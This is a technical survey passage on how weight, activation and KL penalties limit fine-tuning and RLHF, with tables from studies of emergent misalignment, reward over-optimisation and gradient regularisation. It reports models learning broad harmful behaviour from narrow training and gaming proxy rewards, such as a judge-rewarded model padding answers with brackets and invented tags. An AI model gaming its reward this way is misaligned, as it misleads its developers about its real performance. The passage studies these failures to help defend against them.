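Some of the 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight. The nearly harmless edit is therefore larger by the L0 count, the L1 distance and the L2 distance, so all three penalties would be higher for it than for the harmful edit.

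The super weight sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an activation that is already large. This produces an enormous activation that passes through all the later layers at the same size and position, whatever the prompt. The super weight also lowers the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicts "cold" with probability 81.4%, while the edited model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues restored the enormous activation, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

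Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models but found that removing weights chosen for their size alone had no measurable effect in five others. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. However, their search may have missed the important weights, since Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activations.

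Subramanian and colleagues also limited how many weights could change by training a few and freezing the rest. They used OLMo-1B, a small open model that scores 60.65% on a set of science questions where guessing gives about 25%. Training only the 4,096 weights ranked highest by size reduced accuracy to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.18%.

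A collapse like this is easy to notice because the model stops working, but a safety penalty has to catch changes that leave the model fluent and capable.

### Why direction matters

These results are less mysterious once one asks how much the outputs change for a given change in the weights. For a small change $\delta$, the KL divergence between the new and old output distributions, averaged over a set of prompts, is approximately

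$$\mathrm{KL}\;\approx\;\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}F_{jk}\,\delta_j\,\delta_k.$$

The table of numbers $F_{jk}$ is the Fisher information matrix, and elastic weight consolidation uses only its diagonal, $F_j=F_{jj}$.

Suppose a network has two weights that don't interact, and $F$ is 10,000 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Changing the first by 0.01 moves the output distribution by 0.5 nats, while the same change to the second moves it by 0.000000005 nats. An L2 penalty adds the same amount in both cases.

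A limit on the L2 distance therefore bounds behaviour only together with a limit on sensitivity. If the distance is at most $r$ and $F_{\max}$ is the largest sensitivity in any direction, the divergence is at most about $\tfrac12F_{\max}r^2$. Combining this with the earlier bound for a sub-Gaussian proxy error gives

$$\Delta\;\lesssim\;\sigma\,r\,\sqrt{F_{\max}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the growth of the gap between proxy and true score. In the two-weight example, a limit of $r=0.01$ keeps $\Delta$ below about $\sigma$. But it also holds the second weight to a change of 0.01, when that weight could move by about 100 before it had the same effect. A limit strict enough for the most sensitive direction can easily prevent learning in all the others.

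Elastic weight consolidation is meant to fix this by penalising changes to sensitive weights more heavily. But it penalises each weight separately. If 1,000 equally sensitive weights all push the output in the same direction, their effects add up before the squaring, and the true divergence is 1,000 times what the diagonal formula gives. The sensitivity estimate $F_j$ also depends on the prompts used to compute it. A weight that matters only for a rare kind of prompt gets an $F_j$ near zero, so changing it adds almost nothing to the penalty.

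A low-rank update is a coordinated change of this kind. A rank-1 change to a matrix, $ba^\top$, adds $b\,(a\cdot x)$ to the layer's output for an input $x$, so it shifts the output along $b$ for every input that points along $a$. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a random change with the same L2 size shifts the output for its most affected input by only about one thirty-second as much as the rank-1 change does.

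Subramanian and colleagues found that LoRA doesn't depend on its largest changes. When they froze the 1,000 positions that LoRA had changed most and trained again, OLMo-1B scored 62.77%, compared with 62.72% without the freeze. LoRA's effect seems to be spread over many small changes.

### Broad misalignment from a rank-1 update

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a language model to write insecure code without telling the user can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated how small an update could produce it. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), Turner and Soligo's paper and its companion produced the effect with rank-1 updates in only a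 few layers, in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights.

Rao, Gong and colleagues independently reproduced this result in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They froze the 14 billion weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and trained a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. The model soon began to give harmful answers to harmless questions on other subjects. Rank 1 is the lowest possible, but a scaling factor multiplied the adapter's effect by 256.

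Rao and colleagues are sceptical about other claims in this area. In their first runs, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model and protect it against further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the lengths matched, the protection largely disappeared. This is a good reason to distrust precise misalignment rates and claims of an easy cure, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the narrower claim that a rank-1 update is enough.

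A tighter limit can make the problem worse. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on insecure code. As the rank of the LoRA update rose, the share of coherent prose answers that were misaligned fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, while insecure code became more common. The model apparently learned the narrow task itself when a higher rank gave it more freedom, but adopted a general bad character that also fit the data when the rank was low. Smaller models didn't show this pattern, so it may not hold for low-rank training in general.

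According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller change in its weights than it needs to become misaligned on one subject only. If so, an L2 penalty on that change favours general misalignment over narrow misalignment. Suppose both solutions fit the training data equally well, and the general one lies 3 units from the starting weights while the narrow one lies 5 units away. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalties are 0.9 and 2.5, so the generally misaligned model has the lower total loss.

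### Reinforcement learning changes few weights anyway

An L0 penalty on weights may also have little effect, because reinforcement learning already tends to leave most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were the same, although none of the developers had used a sparsity penalty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86.0% of its starting weights after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

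All of these reinforcement learning runs left at least 60% of the weights unchanged without being required to, so a rule requiring this would be less strict than it sounds. In a model with hundreds of billions of weights, changing 14% of them still means changing tens of billions.

The two common measures of an update's size, the number of weights it changes and its rank, also give different results here. Reinforcement learning changes few weights, but its updates have nearly full rank. In the four models where Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the rank, the average was above 99% of the maximum possible. LoRA updates have very low rank but change nearly every weight in the matrices they apply to. Limiting either the number of changed weights or the rank would therefore leave the other almost unconstrained.

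The counts depend on a threshold, because Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. They also depend on rounding, because in the 16-bit format of these models, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, and a smaller change may vanish when the developer saves the model. But the contrast with supervised fine-tuning is far too large for the threshold alone to explain, since the threshold was the same for both.

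Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause is that reinforcement learning trains on text close to what the model already produces. Adding a KL penalty on the outputs had little effect on how many weights changed. They didn't test whether the models with fewer changes exploited their rewards less.

### Weight, activation and output distances compared

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways to stop what a model learns in one subject from affecting its behaviour in others. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medicine, as a test case for the more useful problem of teaching a skill without its side effects. Each method could use about 300 examples of good behaviour, which they call alignment data.

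- **Output distance.** A KL penalty keeps the model's output probabilities on the alignment data close to the original model's.
- **Activation distance.** A squared penalty does the same for the activations at every layer.
- **Weight methods.** Safe LoRA projects the update onto directions that separate an aligned model from its unaligned base. O-LoRA learns the task and the alignment data in low-rank updates at right angles to each other.
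- **Gradient projection.** Each training step for the task drops the part that lies along the gradient for the alignment data.
- **Training on the examples.** The last two methods add the alignment data to the training set, or train the model to prefer good answers to bad ones (direct preference optimisation).

The KL penalty and direct preference optimisation gave the best combinations of learning the task and behaving well elsewhere. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods in the plots, and O-LoRA did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out.

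The second experiment used Gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google, and problems about greatest common divisors. Users in the training data proposed only correct answers, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. The alignment data showed the model correcting mistakes about capital cities. Gradient projection did best this time, and the KL and activation penalties were also promising. Safe LoRA again did poorly. With six runs per method, the uncertainty was large, so the ranking of the better methods may not be reliable.

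Kaczér and colleagues give fuller numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad answers in four fields, with no penalty, a KL penalty, or a penalty on the squared distance between activations at every fifth layer. A GPT-4o-mini judge scored the answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, first on general questions and then on questions in the field of training. A high percentage in the field of training means that the model learned to give bad answers there, as it was trained to.

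| Field | General: no penalty | General: KL | General: activations | In field: no penalty | In field: KL | In field: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 53.0 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 22.0 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 51.3 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 17.7 |

The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by 90% to 92% in every field. The activation penalty had almost no effect. All of these runs used LoRA with rank 32, so the misalignment in a quarter of the general answers arose despite a limit on rank.

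The activation result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty may have been too weak to matter at any setting tried. It also left learning within the field intact, and raising its coefficient from 0.01 to 1.0 had hardly any effect. Azarbal and colleagues did get some benefit from an activation penalty, which they applied to every layer and measured on alignment data instead of the training data.

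There is reason to expect trouble at any penalty strength, though, because a squared distance adds the same amount for a unit of movement in any direction, however much that direction matters. Later layers respond to some directions in the activations much more than to others, just as outputs respond to some weights more than others. Rao and colleagues, for example, cite work by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that traces a model's refusals to a single direction.

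Neither comparison includes diff pruning, elastic weight consolidation or a plain L2 penalty on the weights. The case against these methods is therefore indirect and rests on the sensitivity argument and the super weight and rank-1 results.

### The cost to the intended task

The KL penalty also interfered with what the model was supposed to learn, reducing learning within the field by 31% to 62% in the table above. Kaczér and colleagues then tried harmless tasks, including algebra problems in which the usual symbols have new meanings, so a plus sign might stand for multiplication.

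| Task | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, usual symbols | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra, redefined symbols (three versions) | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% |
| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics, by reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The model learned nothing from the task with redefined symbols. The penalty adds to the loss whenever the output probabilities move, whether or not a developer wants the new behaviour, and the original model almost never gave the right answers to this task. The Faroese result is more encouraging, because that task was also new to the model and the penalty helped slightly. Most of these figures come from single runs, but Kaczér and colleagues found the improvement in Faroese again when they repeated the experiment.

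The school mathematics score depends heavily on the coefficient. The table gives the score for a coefficient of 0.1. At 0.3 it was 78.3%, and at 1.0 it fell to 61.3%, lower than with no training.

Part of this drawback arises because Kaczér and colleagues computed the divergence on the training data, where the penalty directly opposed what the model was meant to learn. Azarbal and colleagues computed it on separate alignment data, which leaves the model freer to change on the task. But the protection then depends on how closely the alignment data resembles the prompts that need protecting. In the divisor experiment, corrections about divisors were the only alignment data that stopped the model agreeing with wrong answers about divisors. Azarbal and colleagues still found a trade-off between learning and alignment with every method.

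Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results without any distance penalty. They added 5% of ordinary instruction-following examples to the training data, choosing ones to which an aligned model assigns a much higher probability than a misaligned model does. This cut general misalignment by 94.3% on average and left learning within the field intact. However, 11% to 15% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 1% to 2% under the KL penalty.

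The KL penalty's protection can also be short-lived. Kaczér and colleagues report that a model trained with the penalty in the 2026 experiments by Soligo, Turner and colleagues became broadly misaligned again after a little further training without it.

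## The KL penalty in language model training

Kaczér and colleagues added the KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning in most of their experiments. The penalty is more common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the model writes its own answers and a reward model scores them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the KL-penalised objective to work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which Ziegler and colleagues adapted for language models in 2019.

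### One training step

With a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference, each training step goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes one or more responses to a prompt.
2. The reward model gives each complete response a score.
3. The program computes the log-probability of every token in the response under the current policy and under the reference. It adds up the differences, multiplies the total by $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the score.
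4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that responses with above-average results become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a response has four tokens. The current policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, while the reference gives them 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.22, 0, 0.41 and 1.10, which add up to 1.73. If the reward model's score is 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalised reward is $2 - 0.1 \times 1.73 \approx 1.83$.

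A single response can have a negative log-ratio, in which case the penalty raises the reward. But the expected value of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which is never negative. The training program can therefore estimate the divergence from sampled responses instead of comparing the two models on every possible response, which would be infeasible.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most implementations apply the reward model's score at the end of the response and the penalty at each token. An exploit that changes only a few tokens can therefore incur little penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training without an answer key, where the model answers each question several times and earns a reward for agreeing with the majority. The model can earn this reward by always giving the same final answer, whatever its reasoning. This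 adds to the penalty only at the few tokens of the answer, while changing the reasoning would add to it at hundreds.

The training algorithm in that analysis is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several responses to the same prompt. Its penalty on each token is $r-\ln r-1$, where $r$ is the reference probability divided by the new one. This penalty has the same average as the log-ratio but is never negative. If the probability of a one-token answer rises from 1% to 99%, the penalty is 3.6. With $\lambda = 0.04$, this subtracts 0.14 points, which is small compared with the 1-point reward for agreement.

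Even an accurate estimate of the KL divergence can produce the wrong weight updates, depending on where the program uses it. For example, a programmer might add the average log-ratio of the sampled responses to the training loss instead of changing the scores. The gradient of that term averages to zero because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so the penalty has no systematic effect. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several such choices and found that those with unbiased gradients produced models that performed better, both on the training tasks and on others. Two experiments described as using a "KL penalty" may therefore have tested different things.

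### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a simple formula, which an earlier section used without proof. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\hat R(y)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

With $Z$ as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the formula is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\Big(\frac{\hat R(y)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

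Taking logarithms gives $\hat R(y)=\lambda\ln\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\lambda\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference and leaves

$$\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Lambert gives the same derivation in more steps.

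To see what happens to proxy errors, write the proxy score as the true score $R$ plus the error $e$ and compare two responses, A and B:

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}\cdot\exp\Big(\frac{R(B)-R(A)}{\lambda}\Big)\cdot\exp\Big(\frac{e(B)-e(A)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

The last factor is due entirely to the proxy error. Suppose a user asks a question that the model can't answer. Response A admits this and has a true score of 1. Response B invents an answer and has a true score of 0. The reward model scores A correctly but overrates B by 2 points, so B gets the higher proxy score. The reference model produces response B 10% of the time.

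| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Factor from the error | Share of B, correct reward | Share of B, proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 6.3% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 3.9% | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 1.5% | 45.1% |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 0.07% | 94.3% |

Halving the coefficient squares the factor by which a reward error multiplies the odds. As the coefficient falls, the effect of the same 2-point error grows from less than threefold to more than twenty-thousandfold. Under a chi-squared penalty, which a later section covers, the probability ratio grows only in proportion to the reward.

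With three responses, the same formula produces the typical pattern of over-optimisation. Suppose the reference gives a mediocre response 89.9% of the time, a good one 10% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. These responses have proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2, and true scores of 0, 1 and −1. The average true score is 0.10 under the reference. It rises to 0.22 at $\lambda=1$ and to 0.49 at $\lambda=0.35$, because the good response becomes common before the exploit does. It then falls to −0.19 at $\lambda=0.2$ and −0.99 at $\lambda=0.1$. The average proxy score rises throughout, so monitoring it would not detect the fall in the true score.

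The reference's probabilities offer limited protection. The penalty rules out responses with a reference probability of zero, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, although whole responses can be extremely unlikely. At $\lambda = 0.05$, a reward advantage of 2.3 points is enough to make a response with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ about as common as one that the reference gives nearly every time. In practice, training has to sample such a response, or steps that lead towards it, before it can reinforce it. The next section covers rewards extreme enough to make the penalty ineffective with almost no KL divergence.

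The formula also preserves the reference model's bad outputs. Even with a correct reward, the probability of the invented answer in the table never reaches zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a model trained almost to the optimum can make bad outputs rarer only by giving up some of its penalised reward. In its experiments, this trade-off was noticeable at a coefficient of 10, but at 0.1 and 1 the results were essentially the same as without a penalty.

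### How far optimisation can go before the true score falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this rise and fall. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against a proxy and scored each result with the gold model.

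They compared two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, whose KL divergence they calculated from a formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to about 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n=60{,}000$, so a sixtyfold increase in sampling adds only about 4 nats.

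With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the following curves fitted the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the eventual loss. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues note that this curve probably fails very close to the reference, where its slope is infinite.

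Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then found that it held up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and warn that the trends might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

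KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the reference model than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement, and also for the same damage from over-optimisation. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with several KL coefficients. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given KL divergence the score was the same as without a penalty. Stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would therefore have given the same gold score.

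The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, and so widened the gap between proxy and gold. The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests why. The penalised optimum has the highest proxy score of any policy at the same distance from the reference, but nothing in the formula makes it favour the better of two responses that the proxy rates equally.

Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO also restrains each update from moving the policy too far from a recent version. They found that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but didn't know why.

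Lambert, by contrast, says that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to reach that distance. He gives no measurement to compare with that of Gao and colleagues. Some later experiments, described below, show that the penalty has a benefit beyond that of early stopping, so whether the two are equivalent probably depends on the training setup.

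Gao and colleagues also used their curve to predict the effect of periodically retraining the reward model on fresh responses. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances $d$ add up across rounds, splitting a run into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d\ln k$. Each doubling of the number of rounds then adds $0.69\,\beta d$, although this can't continue once the rounds become very short. They didn't test this prediction.

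### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Some developers do not use reward models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known of the direct alignment algorithms, relies on the formula for $\pi^*$. For two responses to the same prompt, the constant $\lambda\ln Z$ cancels, so the difference in reward is $\lambda$ times the difference in their log-ratios. DPO trains the policy to give the preferred response the larger log-ratio. It has no separate KL penalty term, but $\lambda$ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

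Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that this doesn't prevent over-optimisation. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\lambda$ and three algorithms: DPO, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human ones. For all three algorithms, the share of comparisons the model won rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased.

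Runs with a weak penalty often performed best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed difference between the log-ratios instead of continually increasing it, over-optimised less, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation.

The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But the best-of-$n$ curve, which is quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for either formula.

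Over-optimisation can occur without a reward model, even though there is no separate score to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to how little the training objective constrains the policy. The loss depends only on the responses in the data set, so a policy can achieve a low loss while shifting probability to responses that nobody has compared.

They also tested an extra penalty on length, since DPO tends to make answers longer. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. At low KL divergences, the model did worse than one trained without the length penalty. Length was evidently only one of the errors that training could exploit.

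A tight KL limit can even make a simple error of this kind more likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length predicted its log-ratio better in smaller models and in models that had moved less from the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies more on features that are easy to learn, and length is one of the easiest.

### Choosing when to stop

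Even if a penalty often works like early stopping, the designer still has to decide where to stop without seeing the true score. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from the geometry of occupancy measures.

The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a flat-sided solid. Average reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward function has a fixed direction. Training on the proxy moves the policy's occupancy measure in the proxy's direction, which also raises the average true reward as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees.

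Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can then only move along it. The proxy score still rises, but the policy is now moving in a different direction, and the true score may fall. The path turns further at each new face, so this risk grows as training continues.

Suppose a policy can perform two behaviours with frequencies $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1. The proxy reward is $x+0.5y$ and the true reward is $x-0.3y$. Starting from zero, the steepest path for the proxy increases $y$ half as fast as $x$. When $x$ reaches 1, the proxy reward is 1.25 and the true reward is 0.85. After that, only $y$ can grow, and by the time it reaches 1, the proxy reward has risen to 1.5 and the true reward has fallen to 0.7.

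The stopping rule requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. The proxy reward gained per unit of movement is highest while the policy can move freely. Training stops once this gain falls below $\sin\theta$ times that maximum. Below this threshold, the angle between the policy's path and the proxy's direction exceeds $90^\circ-\theta$, so some true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy would be falling.

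In the example, the true angle is about 43 degrees, so the threshold is $\sin 43^\circ$, or about 68% of the maximum gain. On the face, the gain falls to 45% of the maximum, so the rule correctly stops the policy there. But if the designer believed the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be 34%, and the policy would continue to the worse result. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if $\theta$ is too small, the method may do no better than unrestricted training.

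They tested their account on grid worlds and other small artificial environments. One of their methods for varying the strength of optimisation rewards randomness in the agent's choices, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniformly random policy as the reference. The true score rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rewards were randomly generated, so this figure doesn't estimate how often carefully designed proxies fail.

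The stopping rule prevented the drop in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any plausible true reward would begin to fall. It also needs the occupancy measure, which takes a lot of resources to estimate in large environments. Karwowski and colleagues didn't test the rule on language models.

### Resetting the reference

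Another option is to update the reference during training. A procedure known as reference resets replaces the reference with the current policy at a fixed interval of training steps. Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to keep the KL term from outweighing the reward late in long runs.

In theory, resets have the same effect as lowering the coefficient. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies every response's probability by $\exp(\hat R/\lambda)$, so after $i$ rounds the policy is the optimum for the original reference with a coefficient of $\lambda/i$. In the example of the invented answer, five rounds at $\lambda=1$ would give the same 94.3% as a single run at $\lambda=0.2$.

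Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that real training behaves differently. They trained models on the same summarising task, using a large reward model as the true objective. The table shows how often that reward model scored the trained model's summary higher than the one in the data set.

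| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On the smallest Pythia model, neither lowering the coefficient from the start nor lowering it in steps to $\lambda/i$ matched the resets, though lowering it in steps was better than keeping it fixed. Since the optimal policies would be the same, the difference must come from the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues noticed that after the reward levelled off in each round, the policy settled into a region where small changes to its weights hardly affected the reward. The proxy also became more accurate on the policy's responses during this phase.

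### Why a flat region may be safer

To see why flatness might matter, suppose a judge model gives full marks to a wrong answer that contains a particular string of brackets, but the score drops sharply if one bracket is removed. The two answers mean the same thing, so their true scores should be nearly equal, and most of the difference must be proxy error.

Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose the true scores of two similar answers never differ by more than $m$, but with probability $p$ the policy produces a similar pair whose proxy scores differ by more than $K$, where $K>m$. Then the reward model's average loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

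$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(m)\big)^2\,p,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of preference. For $K=2$, $m=0.5$ and $p=0.1$, the excess is at least 0.013. A flat region contains fewer such pairs, which removes this source of error.

Their method, gradient regularisation, therefore penalises the slope of the average proxy reward instead of the distance from a reference:

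$$\max_\phi\; J(\pi_\phi,\hat R)-\gamma\,\big\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\pi_\phi,\hat R)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi$ is the policy's weights and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero at the top of any smooth peak, but the sides of a narrow peak are steep, so the penalty steers training away from narrow peaks. To estimate the extra gradient, the program computes the ordinary gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. Each update takes about two and a half times as long, but in these experiments generating the responses took far longer than either version of the update.

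The argument covers only sharp errors. If a reward model's scores rise steadily with answer length, the error is smooth, and optimisation may lead to a broad, flat region of long, unhelpful answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even encourage reward hacking if a proxy has flat but wrong peaks, though they didn't observe this. The proof also assumes that actions vary continuously, whereas text consists of discrete tokens, so the evidence for language models is experimental.

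### Four ways to train against the same proxy

Ackermann and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5 models against training with no penalty, with a KL penalty and with reference resets. In the chat task, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and also judged the final answers against reference answers. The mathematics task used a set of school problems, and the reward came either from a fixed rule that checked the answer or from a small judge model. All figures are percentages of wins in the chat task and of correct answers in mathematics.

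| Task | Model size | Before | No penalty | KL | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Chat | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Chat | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |
| Mathematics, judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
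| Mathematics, judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row. Ackermann and colleagues also repeated the whole chat procedure for the 1.5B model, including the training of the reward model, to get three reward models of different accuracy. Resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation with the most accurate one, which left less to exploit, but gradient regularisation was clearly better with the two weaker ones.

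The chat results differ from the earlier finding that a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping. All the chat runs, including those with no penalty, were stopped early based on their win rate during training, so a penalty should have added little. Instead, it raised the 3B model's win rate from 44.2% to 52.8%. One possible reason for the difference is that Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, so they didn't use PPO's indirect brake.

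The KL penalty helped most when the reward came from the judge. Without a penalty, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell to 1.9%, far below its starting level. In similar runs with the 0.5B model, the judge's score rose sharply while the model filled its answers with brackets and invented tags. With the rule-based reward, where the answer is harder to fake, the penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy by about eight points and made little difference to the 1.5B model.

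The gap between gradient regularisation and KL in mathematics is less reliable than it looks. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the KL coefficient for these tasks, but reused the value of 0.05 from the chat experiments. They didn't tune $\gamma$ either, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and found that the higher one helped. A better coefficient or learning rate for KL might have narrowed the gap. The chat comparison is stronger because they searched for good settings of each method. For the 3B model, though, they tried only one value of $\gamma$ and two KL coefficients.

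### Which training recipes keep the penalty

Lambert writes that the KL penalty is still standard in RLHF, but that many recent reasoning models, which learn from rewards that a program can verify, are trained without it. He warns that developers may use a technique without reporting it, so the published recipes may be incomplete.

| Recipe | KL term | Reason given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
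| Magistral, Open Reasoner Zero, RAGEN, Skywork OR-1 | Removed | Longer runs, rewards less prone to over-optimisation, more exploration | Lambert |
| GLM-4.5, Olmo 3 | Removed | Allows a larger departure from the starting model | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Kept | Stable training | Ackermann and colleagues |
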